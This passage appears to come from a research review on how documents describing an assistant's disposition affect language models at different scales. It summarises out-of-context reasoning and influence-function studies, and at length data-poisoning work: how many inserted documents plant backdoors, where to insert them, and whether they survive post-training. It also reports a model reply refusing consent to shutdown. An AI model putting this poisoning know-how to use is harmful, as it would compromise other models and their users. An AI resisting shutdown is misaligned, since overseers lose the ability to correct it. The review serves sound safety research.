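In another version, they added accurate descriptions of countries that did appear in the examples. This gave the model evidence that such statements could be trusted, much as the extra chatbots did in Berglund and colleagues' work. The shifts for the four GPT-3 models became 0.61, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.64 nats. The smaller models gained most, and the largest model's advantage almost disappeared.

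A shift could also come from word association, because a model that has often seen "female" near "Italy" may repeat the pairing. Meinke and Evans reduced this risk by balancing statements such as "mostly female" with statements such as "hardly any male". In a stricter check, the descriptions used only words like "men" and "women", so they never contained the exact answers. The GPT-3 shifts were then 0.02, 0.13, 0.29 and 0.35 nats from the smallest model to the largest, which is the most regular growth in the study, even though matching words helps least in this check. Other results do not show the same growth. When the descriptions named a country's cities and the test named the country, the shifts were 0.18, 0.24, 0.15 and 0.22 nats. When the descriptions avoided the answer words, the Llama-2 shift fell from 1.06 nats in the smaller model to 0.37 in the larger.

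Meinke and Evans ran each of their other experiments on a single model, and one of these tested something closer to a disposition than the teacher profiles. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on examples in which an assistant helps with broken objects but refuses all medical questions. They added statements that an AI assistant should answer questions about particular body parts, and left those body parts out of the examples. They then compared the model's probability of beginning a reply with "Sure" to its probability of beginning with "Sorry".

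The descriptions moved the log-odds by 0.58 nats in the intended direction. A shift of Δ turns a starting probability p into

p × e^Δ / (1 − p + p × e^Δ)

With p = 0.01 and Δ = 0.58, the new probability is 0.0179 / 1.0079, or about 1.8%. Meinke and Evans give 3%, which would need a shift of about 1.1 nats. Even a shift of 0.94 nats, the upper end of their confidence interval, would give only 2.5%. The correction makes an already weak effect weaker, and the model would still refuse medical questions almost every time.

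A similar test with weather reports produced a shift of 0.34 nats, but a variant based on even and odd years produced none. Descriptions don't always have a measurable effect, even on a large model.

### Why the two results differ

The most important difference may be the task. Writing "Female" takes no special knowledge, and all of the models in the teacher experiment learned to produce profiles in roughly the right proportions. Giving calling codes or opposites, as in the chatbot experiment, requires abilities that small models lack. If much of the growth in the chatbot experiment came from those abilities, an experiment that doesn't require them should find less growth, as the teacher experiment did.

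The demonstrations also had opposite roles. In the chatbot experiment, they showed other chatbots behaving as described, which encouraged the model to act on what it had read. In the teacher experiment, they established a pattern that the descriptions contradicted. A larger model probably learns both the descriptions and the pattern better, so the pattern's growing influence could partly cancel out that of the descriptions.

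In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly models favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. They tested two model families, one ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters and the other from 410 million to 12 billion. Larger models were better at ignoring false claims in the prompt, but more likely to copy irrelevant words. If the same is true of claims in training documents, a larger model might discount a description that conflicts with its prior. But text in a prompt affects a model differently from text in training data, so this indirect evidence is only a reason to test the idea.

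The choice of units explains less of the gap. Accuracy can exaggerate growth because it counts a reply only when it passes a threshold, while log-odds reflect every small change. But in log-odds, a rise from 10% to 37% is about 1.7 nats, eight times the difference between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models in the teacher experiment. This conversion is rough because the 37% averages very different tasks, but a large gap remains.

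The two experiments changed the task, the demonstrations and the measure together, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed. A better comparison would use a single habit that every model can perform, and would train each model size separately with supporting demonstrations, conflicting demonstrations and no demonstrations. The conflicting case is probably the closest match for forecasting the effect of the Tarrow documents, because the pretraining data will contain many examples of assistants answering confidently.

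### Which documents larger models draw on

Both experiments add documents and observe what changes. Influence functions instead start from a reply and estimate which training passages made it more likely. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Retraining such a model without each passage in turn would take far too much compute, so the method approximates the result with calculus.

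The calculation has three parts. It finds how each parameter would have to change to make the reply more probable. It also finds how each parameter would change if the model trained a little more on a given passage. It then measures how far the two sets of changes agree, after correcting for the fact that some changes disturb the model's other predictions more than others. In symbols, the estimated influence of a passage z on a quantity f, such as the log-probability of the reply, is

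influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where ∇f says how f responds to each parameter, ∇L(z) says how the loss on the passage responds to each parameter, and H describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A positive influence means that more weight on the passage would raise f. H has as many rows and as many columns as the model has parameters, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that treats each layer separately.

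One of their test cases was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and explains that it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another about an Israeli coalition government that had no right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The second described a man close to death in a desert. Both had few words in common with the reply but shared its theme of wanting to go on living.

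Grosse and colleagues found a similar move towards abstraction in programming, mathematical reasoning and text in other languages. This pattern fits the teacher experiment's most consistent result, in which larger GPT-3 models shifted more when the descriptions no longer contained the exact answer words. It is also a reason to expect broader effects in larger models. A small model might connect the Tarrow documents only with questions about dates and names, while a large one might connect them with any situation where an assistant could admit doubt, such as the two ambiguous names in the hospital rota.

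However, the finding concerns which passages rank highest within each model, so it does not show that a fixed set of documents changes a larger model's behaviour more. In a large model, the Tarrow documents might affect replies in more situations, but each document might have less influence because thousands of other passages also affect those replies. The influence on a typical reply was indeed spread over many passages, with a minority of them much stronger than the rest.

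The method is also a limited guide to training because it estimates the effect of a tiny change around the finished model, so it would probably miss large reorganisations during training. Grosse and colleagues analysed pretrained models, although the shutdown reply came from a fine-tuned assistant. They could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, and they left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. A later extension to several training stages, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), suggests that leaving out attention is tolerable. In a model with about 1.6 million parameters, doing so reduced the accuracy score of the estimates from 0.61 to 0.52.

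The models themselves are limited by their sensitivity to the order of phrases. A passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the reply, and almost none if the order was reversed. Similarly, Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" did not become more likely to answer "A" when given B. A document that first shows Tarrow being unsure and then shows it admitting the doubt should therefore have more effect than one that shows the admission first. Paraphrases may help partly because they supply both orders.

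### Results from newer models

*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) studied more recent models, mainly Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It used short computer programs instead of chatbot habits. The models saw the code of 100 invented arithmetic functions, with examples of each applied to numbers. They then saw the code of another 100 functions without examples, and had to work out the results for new inputs when given only a function's name.

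The 14-billion-parameter model answered 37% of these tests correctly, and every model scored zero before training. The training data had to include both the code of the tested functions and other functions that came with examples, since training on either group alone had little or no effect. The prompts around the code also had to vary. In the chatbot experiment, varied prompts were necessary too, but the extra demonstrations were helpful and not strictly necessary.

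Cook and colleagues report that performance improved with both model size and the amount of data. Larger models also lost less accuracy when the training documents described the functions in ordinary language instead of code. Only GPT-4o had any success at combining two separately learned functions without writing out its reasoning. The functions were invented, so the models had no earlier habits to overcome. Running a function is also a skill, so larger models' better arithmetic could explain some of the improvement. As in the chatbot experiment, accuracy was higher when the instructions were in the prompt.

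They also tested descriptions and demonstrations that support each other, which the teacher experiment did not do. GPT-4o learned new ciphers from their code, from examples skewed towards certain settings, or from both. The code made performance more even across settings, and the combination worked best. A description can therefore correct a bias in the examples when both concern the same task and don't contradict each other.

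Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the chatbot test. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots, then showed them replies in one chatbot's style and asked for the model's name. GPT-4o gave its name as Pangolin 49% of the time without seeing any replies and at least 84% of the time after seeing German ones, so only the increase is evidence of inference. It failed to infer the names of the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini showed no evidence of the ability for any of the three.

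A second experiment trained the models directly on examples of the habit of a chatbot called Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. Training ran for seven rounds, each with a higher proportion of such words. A GPT-4o model first trained on descriptions of Axolotl reached 50% after four rounds, while one without that training took all seven. As with the German film reviews, the descriptions made later training more effective, but here they made no significant difference for the smaller model, GPT-4o mini.

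Imran and colleagues suggest that parameter count explains the contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but two models are too few to establish a scale trend. The models may also differ in training, and GPT-4o, the larger one, succeeded with only one of three names.

### Possible mechanisms

A description could affect behaviour at two times. Meinke and Evans suggest that a model might retrieve the statement and reason from it while replying, or might have drawn the conclusion during training and stored it. Imran and colleagues make a similar distinction for their naming test. A model could work through hidden steps, from German replies to the German habit and from that habit to Pangolin. Or training could place the name and the habit so close together in the model's internal representation that one activates the other.

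The expected effect of size depends on which of these possibilities is true. Hidden reasoning takes several steps within the network, which a small model might be unable to complete even if it remembered every document. Behaviour that comes from simple association should follow recall more closely. The poor scores on the two-document test suggest that chains of steps were hard for the models of 2023. GPT-4o's lone success at combining two functions without written reasoning suggests that size helps with them.

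In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that needs no chain of steps. They studied Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model after fine-tuning that trained a small add-on and left the original parameters unchanged. In one task, the model learned to choose the safe option in a series of decisions and could then report that it was cautious. For every input, the add-on added nearly the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The words this vector made more likely included "cautious" and "lowering".

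They then trained steering vectors directly, without the add-on. These worked at least as well as the add-on on three of the four tasks, including one in which the model had to identify a real city from the distances between a code name and other places. They hypothesise that the original model already represents concepts such as caution, and that fine-tuning pushes its activity towards the relevant one. This would explain the unexpectedly broad behaviour, because many other parts of the model already use that concept.

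If descriptions also work this way, the effect of a document set on a larger model would depend on how well the model already represents the behaviour and how strongly training pushes towards it. Neither of these measures memorization. A model could need very few documents to adopt a familiar habit such as caution and many more to learn an unfamiliar one, even if it recalled both sets equally well.

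A constant push towards doubt would also be a crude way to create a disposition, because it could make Tarrow hesitate over unambiguous rotas as well as ambiguous ones. Wang and colleagues did find that a fixed vector could produce a backdoor, in which the model took risks only when a particular cue was present. But on that task, neither the vector nor the add-on enabled the model to report what it had learned. All four tasks taught behaviour through examples, and the experiments used one model size, so they don't show whether descriptions of a chatbot work in the same way or whether the mechanism changes in larger models.

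## Does a small set of documents lose influence as models and corpora grow?

A small set of documents can keep its effect as models and corpora grow, at least for a simple behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, added 250 documents to the training data of models of different sizes to make them produce gibberish after a particular phrase. This worked about as well in a model with 13 billion parameters as in one with 600 million, although the larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much other text. For facts, however, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a small model failed to learn biographies that made up too small a share of its training text, even after it was trained on each one about 3,000 times.

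### Falling shares and stronger priors

The two sources of dilution, a shrinking share of the corpus and a stronger prior, often occur together but don't have to. Adding a trillion tokens of recipes would shrink the Tarrow documents' share of the corpus without giving the model any new evidence about how AI assistants handle doubt.

A simple counting learner illustrates the effect of a prior. Language models do not literally keep counts, so this is only an illustration. The learner estimates how often an assistant admits uncertainty. It starts with a tendency p, and its prior is worth n earlier observations. It then reads k documents in which the assistant always admits uncertainty. Its new tendency is

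(n × p + k) / (n + k)

Suppose the learner admits uncertainty 5% of the time, then reads 250 documents that each show an example of admitting it. If its prior is worth 100 observations, 5 of them are cases of admitting uncertainty, and the new tendency is 255/350, or 73%. If its prior is worth 10,000 observations, 500 of them are such cases, and the new tendency is 750/10,250, or 7%. The log-odds shift is 3.9 nats with the smaller prior and 0.4 with the larger one.

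| Prior worth | Tendency after 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 observation | 99.6% | 3 |
| 100 observations | 73% | 250 |
| 10,000 observations | 7% | 25,000 |

The number of documents needed rises in proportion to the prior. If a corpus doubles in size and the text about assistants doubles with it, a developer needs twice as many documents to produce the same tendency, so their share of the corpus stays constant. If all the added text is unrelated to assistants, the original number is still enough.

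The top row of the table resembles a backdoor. If a backdoor's cue never occurs in the clean corpus, that corpus contains no evidence about what follows the cue, whether it has 10 billion tokens or 10 trillion. A real model will still tend to continue normally after any unfamiliar phrase, but this tendency is weak compared with what it has learned about a familiar topic.

The Tarrow documents resemble both extremes. The name is new, so the model has little prior about it, but its prior about AI assistants in general could hold back any change when the prompt doesn't mention Tarrow.

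### Count against share

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. For each combination of model and corpus size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the data. They trained each version with three random seeds, making 72 models in total.

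The inserted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table gives their share of each corpus.

| Parameters | Half the usual data | Usual data | Double the usual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 0.0070% of 6 billion | 0.0035% of 12 billion | 0.0018% of 24 billion |
| 2 billion | 0.0021% of 20 billion | 0.0011% of 40 billion | 0.0005% of 80 billion |
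| 7 billion | not tested | 0.0003% of 140 billion | not tested |
| 13 billion | not tested | 0.00016% of 260 billion | not tested |

The test compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the cue. Souly and colleagues counted a rise of 50 as a successful backdoor. With 250 or 500 documents, every combination of model and corpus ended training with a rise of more than 200.

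The backdoor failed with 100 documents. In the 600-million-parameter model with the usual data, those documents made up about 0.0014% of the corpus, nearly nine times the share that 250 documents had in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the backdoor worked. If share determined the outcome, the backdoor should have worked in the smaller model and failed in the larger one.

This failure also shows a weakness in the counting learner. With a prior worth one observation, it would reach 99% after 100 documents, but the real models had learned no usable backdoor by then. They seem to need a minimum number of exposures. In a related experiment, models needed more inserted samples when many of the samples were in the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before each parameter update. Souly and colleagues suggest that the behaviour takes a certain number of successive updates to learn,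 so putting the samples in only a few batches wastes some of them.

The main experiment could have missed a modest scale trend. The minimum number of documents needed lies between 100 and 250 at every model size, so it could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models. Perplexity also measures influence poorly once a model reliably produces gibberish, because additional influence barely changes the output. Progress during training is a finer test, and models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of inserted documents, most clearly in the runs with 500. But the largest corpus tested had 260 billion tokens, and some 8-billion-parameter models now train on 15 trillion, nearly 60 times as many.

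Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and varied the share of inserted samples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on the number of inserted samples the model had seen. In another version, they began inserting samples after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of ordinary training. Each time, the model learned to switch languages after about four batches of inserted samples, so four times as much earlier training did not make it more resistant.

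### Adding unrelated text

In fine-tuning, too, the number of inserted examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a cue was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many inserted examples this backdoor required.

However, the extra examples were all harmless instructions, and the number of ordinary refusals equalled the number of inserted examples at every dataset size. The experiment therefore shows that the backdoor survives dilution by unrelated text, but it does not test dilution by contrary examples, which the counting learner's prior represents and which training a new disposition would usually involve.

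With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 inserted examples were enough for the language-switching backdoor to succeed more than 80% of the time, in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of inserted examples. According to this formula, making the dataset 100 times as large raises the number needed for 80% success by only about five. It puts that number at 32 to 37, lower than in the actual runs, so it is more useful as evidence of a weak relationship than as a way to calculate the threshold.

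The learning rate mattered much more than dataset size. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models, so a comparison between model sizes can mix the effect of size with the effect of the learning rate.

### Clean training after the documents

Later training on unrelated text can still weaken a behaviour. After the Pythia model had learned the German backdoor almost perfectly, Souly and colleagues continued training it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the inserted samples into the earlier data. One version lost the behaviour faster than another at first but retained more of it after 3,000 steps. They compared only three versions and drew no general rule.

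The success rate fell further in fine-tuning, dropping almost to zero when Llama was trained on all the inserted examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones.

In the main pretraining experiment, the documents were spread over the whole run, so each one could offset some of the forgetting since the previous one. But in the usual corpora, the 600-million-parameter model trained on an average of 48 million tokens between inserted documents, while the 13-billion-parameter model trained on about a billion. The larger model still learned the backdoor, which is consistent with the finding by Tirumala and colleagues that larger models retain more of a batch of text after training on it once.

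In fine-tuning, inserted examples were less effective when more clean data came before them. Twenty examples at the beginning left a lasting backdoor in some runs, but 20 at the end did not create one. When the examples came at the end, the model needed fewer of them after training on 1,000 harmless instructions than after 10,000. It looks as though the clean data strengthened a prior, although the harmless instructions were unrelated to the behaviour. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation and suggested only that the earlier fine-tuning somehow made the behaviour harder to learn.

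The order matters for a developer who can choose when to insert documents. If the Tarrow set has 5,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, its 5 million tokens would make up 0.00008% of a 5.9-trillion-token pretraining corpus but 0.005% of a 100-billion-token midtraining corpus. The backdoor results suggest that, when inserting the documents in midtraining, the higher share would matter less than the smaller amount of clean text that follows, though post-training could still remove the behaviour.

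### A balance between dilution and faster learning

Souly and colleagues point out that faster learning in larger models could offset the dilution from their larger corpora. One way to express the idea is

k = c × D^a / N^b

where k is the number of documents needed, D the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and c a constant. The exponent a measures dilution and b measures how much better larger models learn. This formula is only an illustration and does not come from their paper. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, k changes as N^(a − b), so a constant number of documents is enough whenever a equals b.

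The exponents could both be large and cancel out, or both be close to zero. The runs with half and double the data help distinguish these cases because they change D but not N. A fourfold increase in data made no clear difference to the backdoor, so a is probably small for this behaviour. If so, b must be small too, or the larger models would have needed noticeably fewer documents.

That does not make the same balance likely for dispositions. The counting learner suggests that a could be close to 1 when the rest of the corpus contradicts the documents. The documents would then keep their influence only if b were also close to 1. Training models of different sizes on the same data can show whether b is above zero.

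### Larger models trained on the same examples

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on data that included 100 inserted examples linking the phrase "James Bond" with positive sentiment. They then tested the models on 13 classification tasks not used in training, with negative texts that mentioned the phrase. The 3-billion-parameter model classified these texts as positive more than twice as often as the smallest model did. It misclassified nearly all of them, so the test could not show a stronger effect in the largest model. Larger models also needed fewer passes over the data to reach the same error rate.

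In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the models fail at any task when the phrase appeared. The smallest model's score fell by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0. Larger models may have been more resistant because they had a stronger prior for doing these tasks properly, but the experiment did not test this. The two results show that the effect of model size can depend on the behaviour, even within one study.

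The inserted examples could also overwrite what Wan and colleagues describe as an immense prior from pretraining. After 100 of them, models often treated negative texts containing the phrase "this talentless actor" as positive. However, those examples made up about 2% of a fine-tuning set of roughly 5,000, and the models went through that set ten times. They would have far less weight in a pretraining corpus.

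Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, made a much broader comparison by fine-tuning 24 models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 showed an undesirable behaviour. Depending on the dataset, this was answering harmful requests, a negative bias against a politician, or a backdoor that produced insecure code. Because dataset size didn't vary, larger models were trained on the same number and share of these examples as smaller ones.

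They scored each behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning, and fitted the change to the logarithm of model size. The table converts their results after five passes into the additional change for a model ten times as large, assuming they used the natural logarithm.

| Behaviour | Fitted slope | Standard error | Extra change per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
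| Answers harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.15 |
| Shows political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| Writes insecure code after a cue | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.06 |

The results were statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias but not for insecure code. On average, then, b seems to be above zero. But specific and convincing replies raise the score for harmful answers, as does willingness to reply, so larger models' greater ability could account for some of the growth. Bowen and colleagues add that safety training might be easier to remove from larger models. In that case, the examples would expose behaviour the model could already produce, and the trend might not apply to a new habit like Tarrow's.

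One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less harmful behaviour and less political bias than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reverse trend was real at 96% for harmful answers and above 99.9% for bias, after allowing for having singled out the family once they had seen the results. The evidence for insecure code was inconclusive.

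They suggest that distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, may explain this. The smallest Gemma 2 model was also more susceptible than other models of similar size, so the trend could reflect an unusually vulnerable small model rather than an unusually robust large one. Leaving out Gemma 2 makes the overall relationship with size stronger and more consistent. But a developer can't tell in advance whether a new model family will behave like Gemma 2, so the average across the other seven could be misleading.

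### Thresholds for facts in mixed data

Gu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a set of documents' share of the training data can matter more than the number of times the model sees them. They mixed invented biographies with web text and trained models of various sizes on the mixture. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about 320,000 invented people when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data, but began to improve above 30%. At a 20% share, its accuracy was still near zero after training on 512 billion tokens, during which it saw each biography about 3,000 times.

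Their explanation concerns storage. A model has limited capacity, and training favours whatever use of that capacity reduces the total loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants. One more unit of capacity then lowers that loss by αA/M^(α+1). Using the unit for a fact lowers the total loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. The model should therefore learn a fact only if its frequency exceeds a threshold:

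f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so extra capacity helps less with that text and storing rarer facts becomes worthwhile. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from their results on web text, which predicts that the threshold falls in proportion to M^−1.283. They measured an exponent of −1.152, reasonably close to the prediction.

These results also give an estimate of how far faster learning offsets dilution. The number of documents needed is the threshold frequency multiplied by the size of the corpus, so in the earlier formula a is 1 and b is about 1.15. If a model and its corpus both grow tenfold, a fixed set's share of the corpus falls by a factor of 10, but the threshold falls by a factor of 14, so the larger model needs about 30% fewer documents. If only the corpus grows tenfold, the model needs ten times as many.

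For facts, dilution and faster learning may both be strong and nearly cancel out when models and corpora grow together. In the backdoor results, both effects seem to be weak. The number of documents needed stays nearly constant in either case, but the predictions differ for a small model trained on an unusually large corpus. The calculation also depends on training having continued long enough for capacity to be the main limit, which might not be true for a few hundred documents that the model reads once.

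The biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiment made up 20% of the data but covered 320,000 people, so each person got about 0.00006% of the tokens. This helps explain why the biography collection failed while a backdoor succeeded at 0.00016%. All 250 backdoor documents taught the same behaviour, and the models that learned it were much larger. The Tarrow set also teaches a single behaviour.

Gu and colleagues discarded half of the biographies and used the others more often, which raised accuracy across the full collection from near zero to 37%. They also found a threshold when the inserted examples taught models to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to facts. If dispositions have similar thresholds, a developer who covers many habits with a few documents each could leave all of them unlearned.

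### Preferences, text quality and individual examples

A preference is closer to a disposition than a backdoor is, because the clean corpus may already contain text on both sides. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters trained on data with inserted text that favoured one of two entities. The table shows how often the smallest model preferred the favoured entity, averaged over three pairs of entities. Without the inserted text, it did so 55.3% of the time.

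| Share of inserted tokens | Preference for the favoured entity | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 0.12 nats |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 0.40 nats |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 0.83 nats |

Reducing the share of inserted text by a factor of 100 cut the shift by only a factor of seven. At a constant share, the shift stayed roughly the same as models grew, especially at the higher shares, although instruction tuning removed more of it from larger models. But if the larger models were trained on more text, the same share contained more inserted tokens, so a similar shift would mean that each one had less effect.

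Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the effect of corrupted text on a model's general ability to predict clean text. They found that the damage follows an approximate power law:

damage ≈ C × share^s

When the share of corrupted text falls by a factor of 10, the damage falls by a factor of 10^s. Both C and s increased with model size in Halder and colleagues' experiments. A larger C increases the damage at every share, while a larger s makes the damage fade faster as the share shrinks. A larger model could therefore be more sensitive than a small one when corrupted text is common and less sensitive when it is rare. Halder and colleagues used higher shares than Souly and colleagues did, so their results don't establish whether this reversal happens at the shares in the backdoor experiment. The relationship also changed during training,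 and corrupted text may affect overall text quality differently from any particular behaviour.

The most direct measurement of individual examples comes from Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. They studied six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. For each sampled training example, they estimated how far its update moved the model towards the parameters it had at the end of training. For a whole batch, the contribution is

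contribution = ‖θ* − θ_before‖² − ‖θ* − θ_after‖²

where θ* stands for the final parameters and the other two terms for the parameters before and after the update. The size of this contribution tended to fall as models grew. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, corpus growth cannot explain the decline.

Nishida and colleagues warn that different learning rates may explain part of this result. The formula is very sensitive to them because it squares distances. If two models moved in the same directions but one took steps half as large, its contributions would be a quarter of the other's, even if both models had learned equally well from the examples. The formula also measures movement in the parameters, and a small movement can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

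## Do larger models keep implanted behaviour through later training?

Larger models sometimes show more of an implanted behaviour after post-training, but this may be because they learned it better in the first place. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest size trend, after inserting text into pretraining data and then giving every model clean post-training. Other experiments found no steady trend. Most of this evidence concerns backdoors, which are behaviours triggered by a cue. Ordinary training examples may correct a general habit like Tarrow's more easily.

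### Stated rules and shown examples

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main runs, documents inserted to teach a backdoor made up 0.1% of that text. Some models were trained on documents that stated the backdoor's rule, and others on examples of the behaviour. The three stages of post-training (fine-tuning, training on paired replies, and reinforcement learning) contained no inserted text.

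One of the two kinds of cue tested worked much better than the other, and the table gives the results for stated rules with that cue. Each percentage is the share of test prompts on which the behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts, except in the last column, which gives the average rate for a single attempt.

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | After fine-tuning | After all post-training | Range over three runs | Single attempt |
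|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 167 | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 59 | 55.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 25 | 92.0% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

The trend is large on both measures. Between the smallest and largest models, the log-odds rise by 4.4 nats with 32 attempts and by 5.0 nats with one attempt. But runs at the same size varied so much that the best run at 0.6 billion parameters beat the worst at 1.7 billion.

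The behaviour was also uneven across prompts. If every prompt had the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average rate of 10.9%, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.109)³² = 97.5%

The actual figure was 51.9%, so some prompts and some training runs produced the behaviour repeatedly while others rarely or never did. That unevenness would be a serious weakness in a disposition.

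Shown examples had much less effect than stated rules. With the stronger cue, examples produced the behaviour on 3.2% of prompts at 4 billion parameters and on less than 1% at the two smaller sizes. With the weaker cue, stated rules produced it on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest, while examples produced it on about 0% at every size.

Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a response learned from examples, but never correct a belief learned from a stated rule about what a situation calls for. The two sets of documents also differed in format and variety, so stating the rule may not explain the whole gap. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* found the opposite, with examples working better than descriptions. Developers can't yet assume that behaviour taught by either kind of document will last longer.

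### Better learning or better retention?

Hu and colleagues hypothesise that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Their results are equally consistent with larger models learning the association more strongly during pretraining and then losing about as much of it as smaller models.

Measuring the behaviour before post-training would normally separate how well a model learned it from how well the model kept it, but these models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. With the stronger cue, the behaviour appeared after pretraining on 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest, and the three runs of the largest model ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. The first useful comparison is after fine-tuning, when nearly all of the size difference was already present.

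From that point on, we can compare how much of the behaviour survived the other two stages:

retention = rate after all post-training / rate after fine-tuning

| Parameters | Retention, stronger cue | Retention, weaker cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 92% | 68% |
| 1.7 billion | 93% | 59% |
| 4 billion | 101% | 80% |

The largest model has the highest retention in both columns, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The middle model did worse than the smallest with the weaker cue. Training on paired replies barely changed the rates at any size. If larger models retained much more, they must have done so during fine-tuning, where this experiment doesn't separate stronger learning from slower forgetting.

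*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes a mechanism that would help larger models learn more strongly. In its experiments, small networks of different widths trained on a rare task at intervals of 64 to 1,280 training steps. Wider networks retained what they had learned between exposures, while narrower ones learned the task only when the intervals were short. In pretraining, where relevant documents are far apart, the same process would give a larger model a stronger behaviour before post-training began.

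The comparison is further complicated because the smallest model was trained on nearly seven times as much text per parameter as the largest. If rare rules compete with ordinary text for capacity, as rare facts seemed to in Gu and colleagues' experiments, that competition was much stronger in the small models. The trend could then depend partly on the ratio of text to parameters, and would change if the developer trained each model on a different amount of text.

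### Smaller shares and matched corpora

Hu and colleagues also reduced the share of inserted text for the 4-billion-parameter model, using stated rules and the weaker cue. The behaviour appeared on 20.0% of prompts when the share was 0.1%, on 0.8% when it was 0.01% and on 1.4% when it was 0.0005%. Each figure comes from a single run. The 20.0% is the highest of the three main runs at that size, which averaged 10.5%, so the real fall is probably less steep. Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise at the lowest share, from 8 prompts in 1,000 to 14, to chance.

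In a further set of runs, each model trained on a corpus proportional to its size, so all the models had the same number of tokens per parameter. The next table shows the runs with 50,000 inserted documents, again with stated rules and the weaker cue.

| Parameters | Corpus | Share of inserted text | Prompts showing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
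| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

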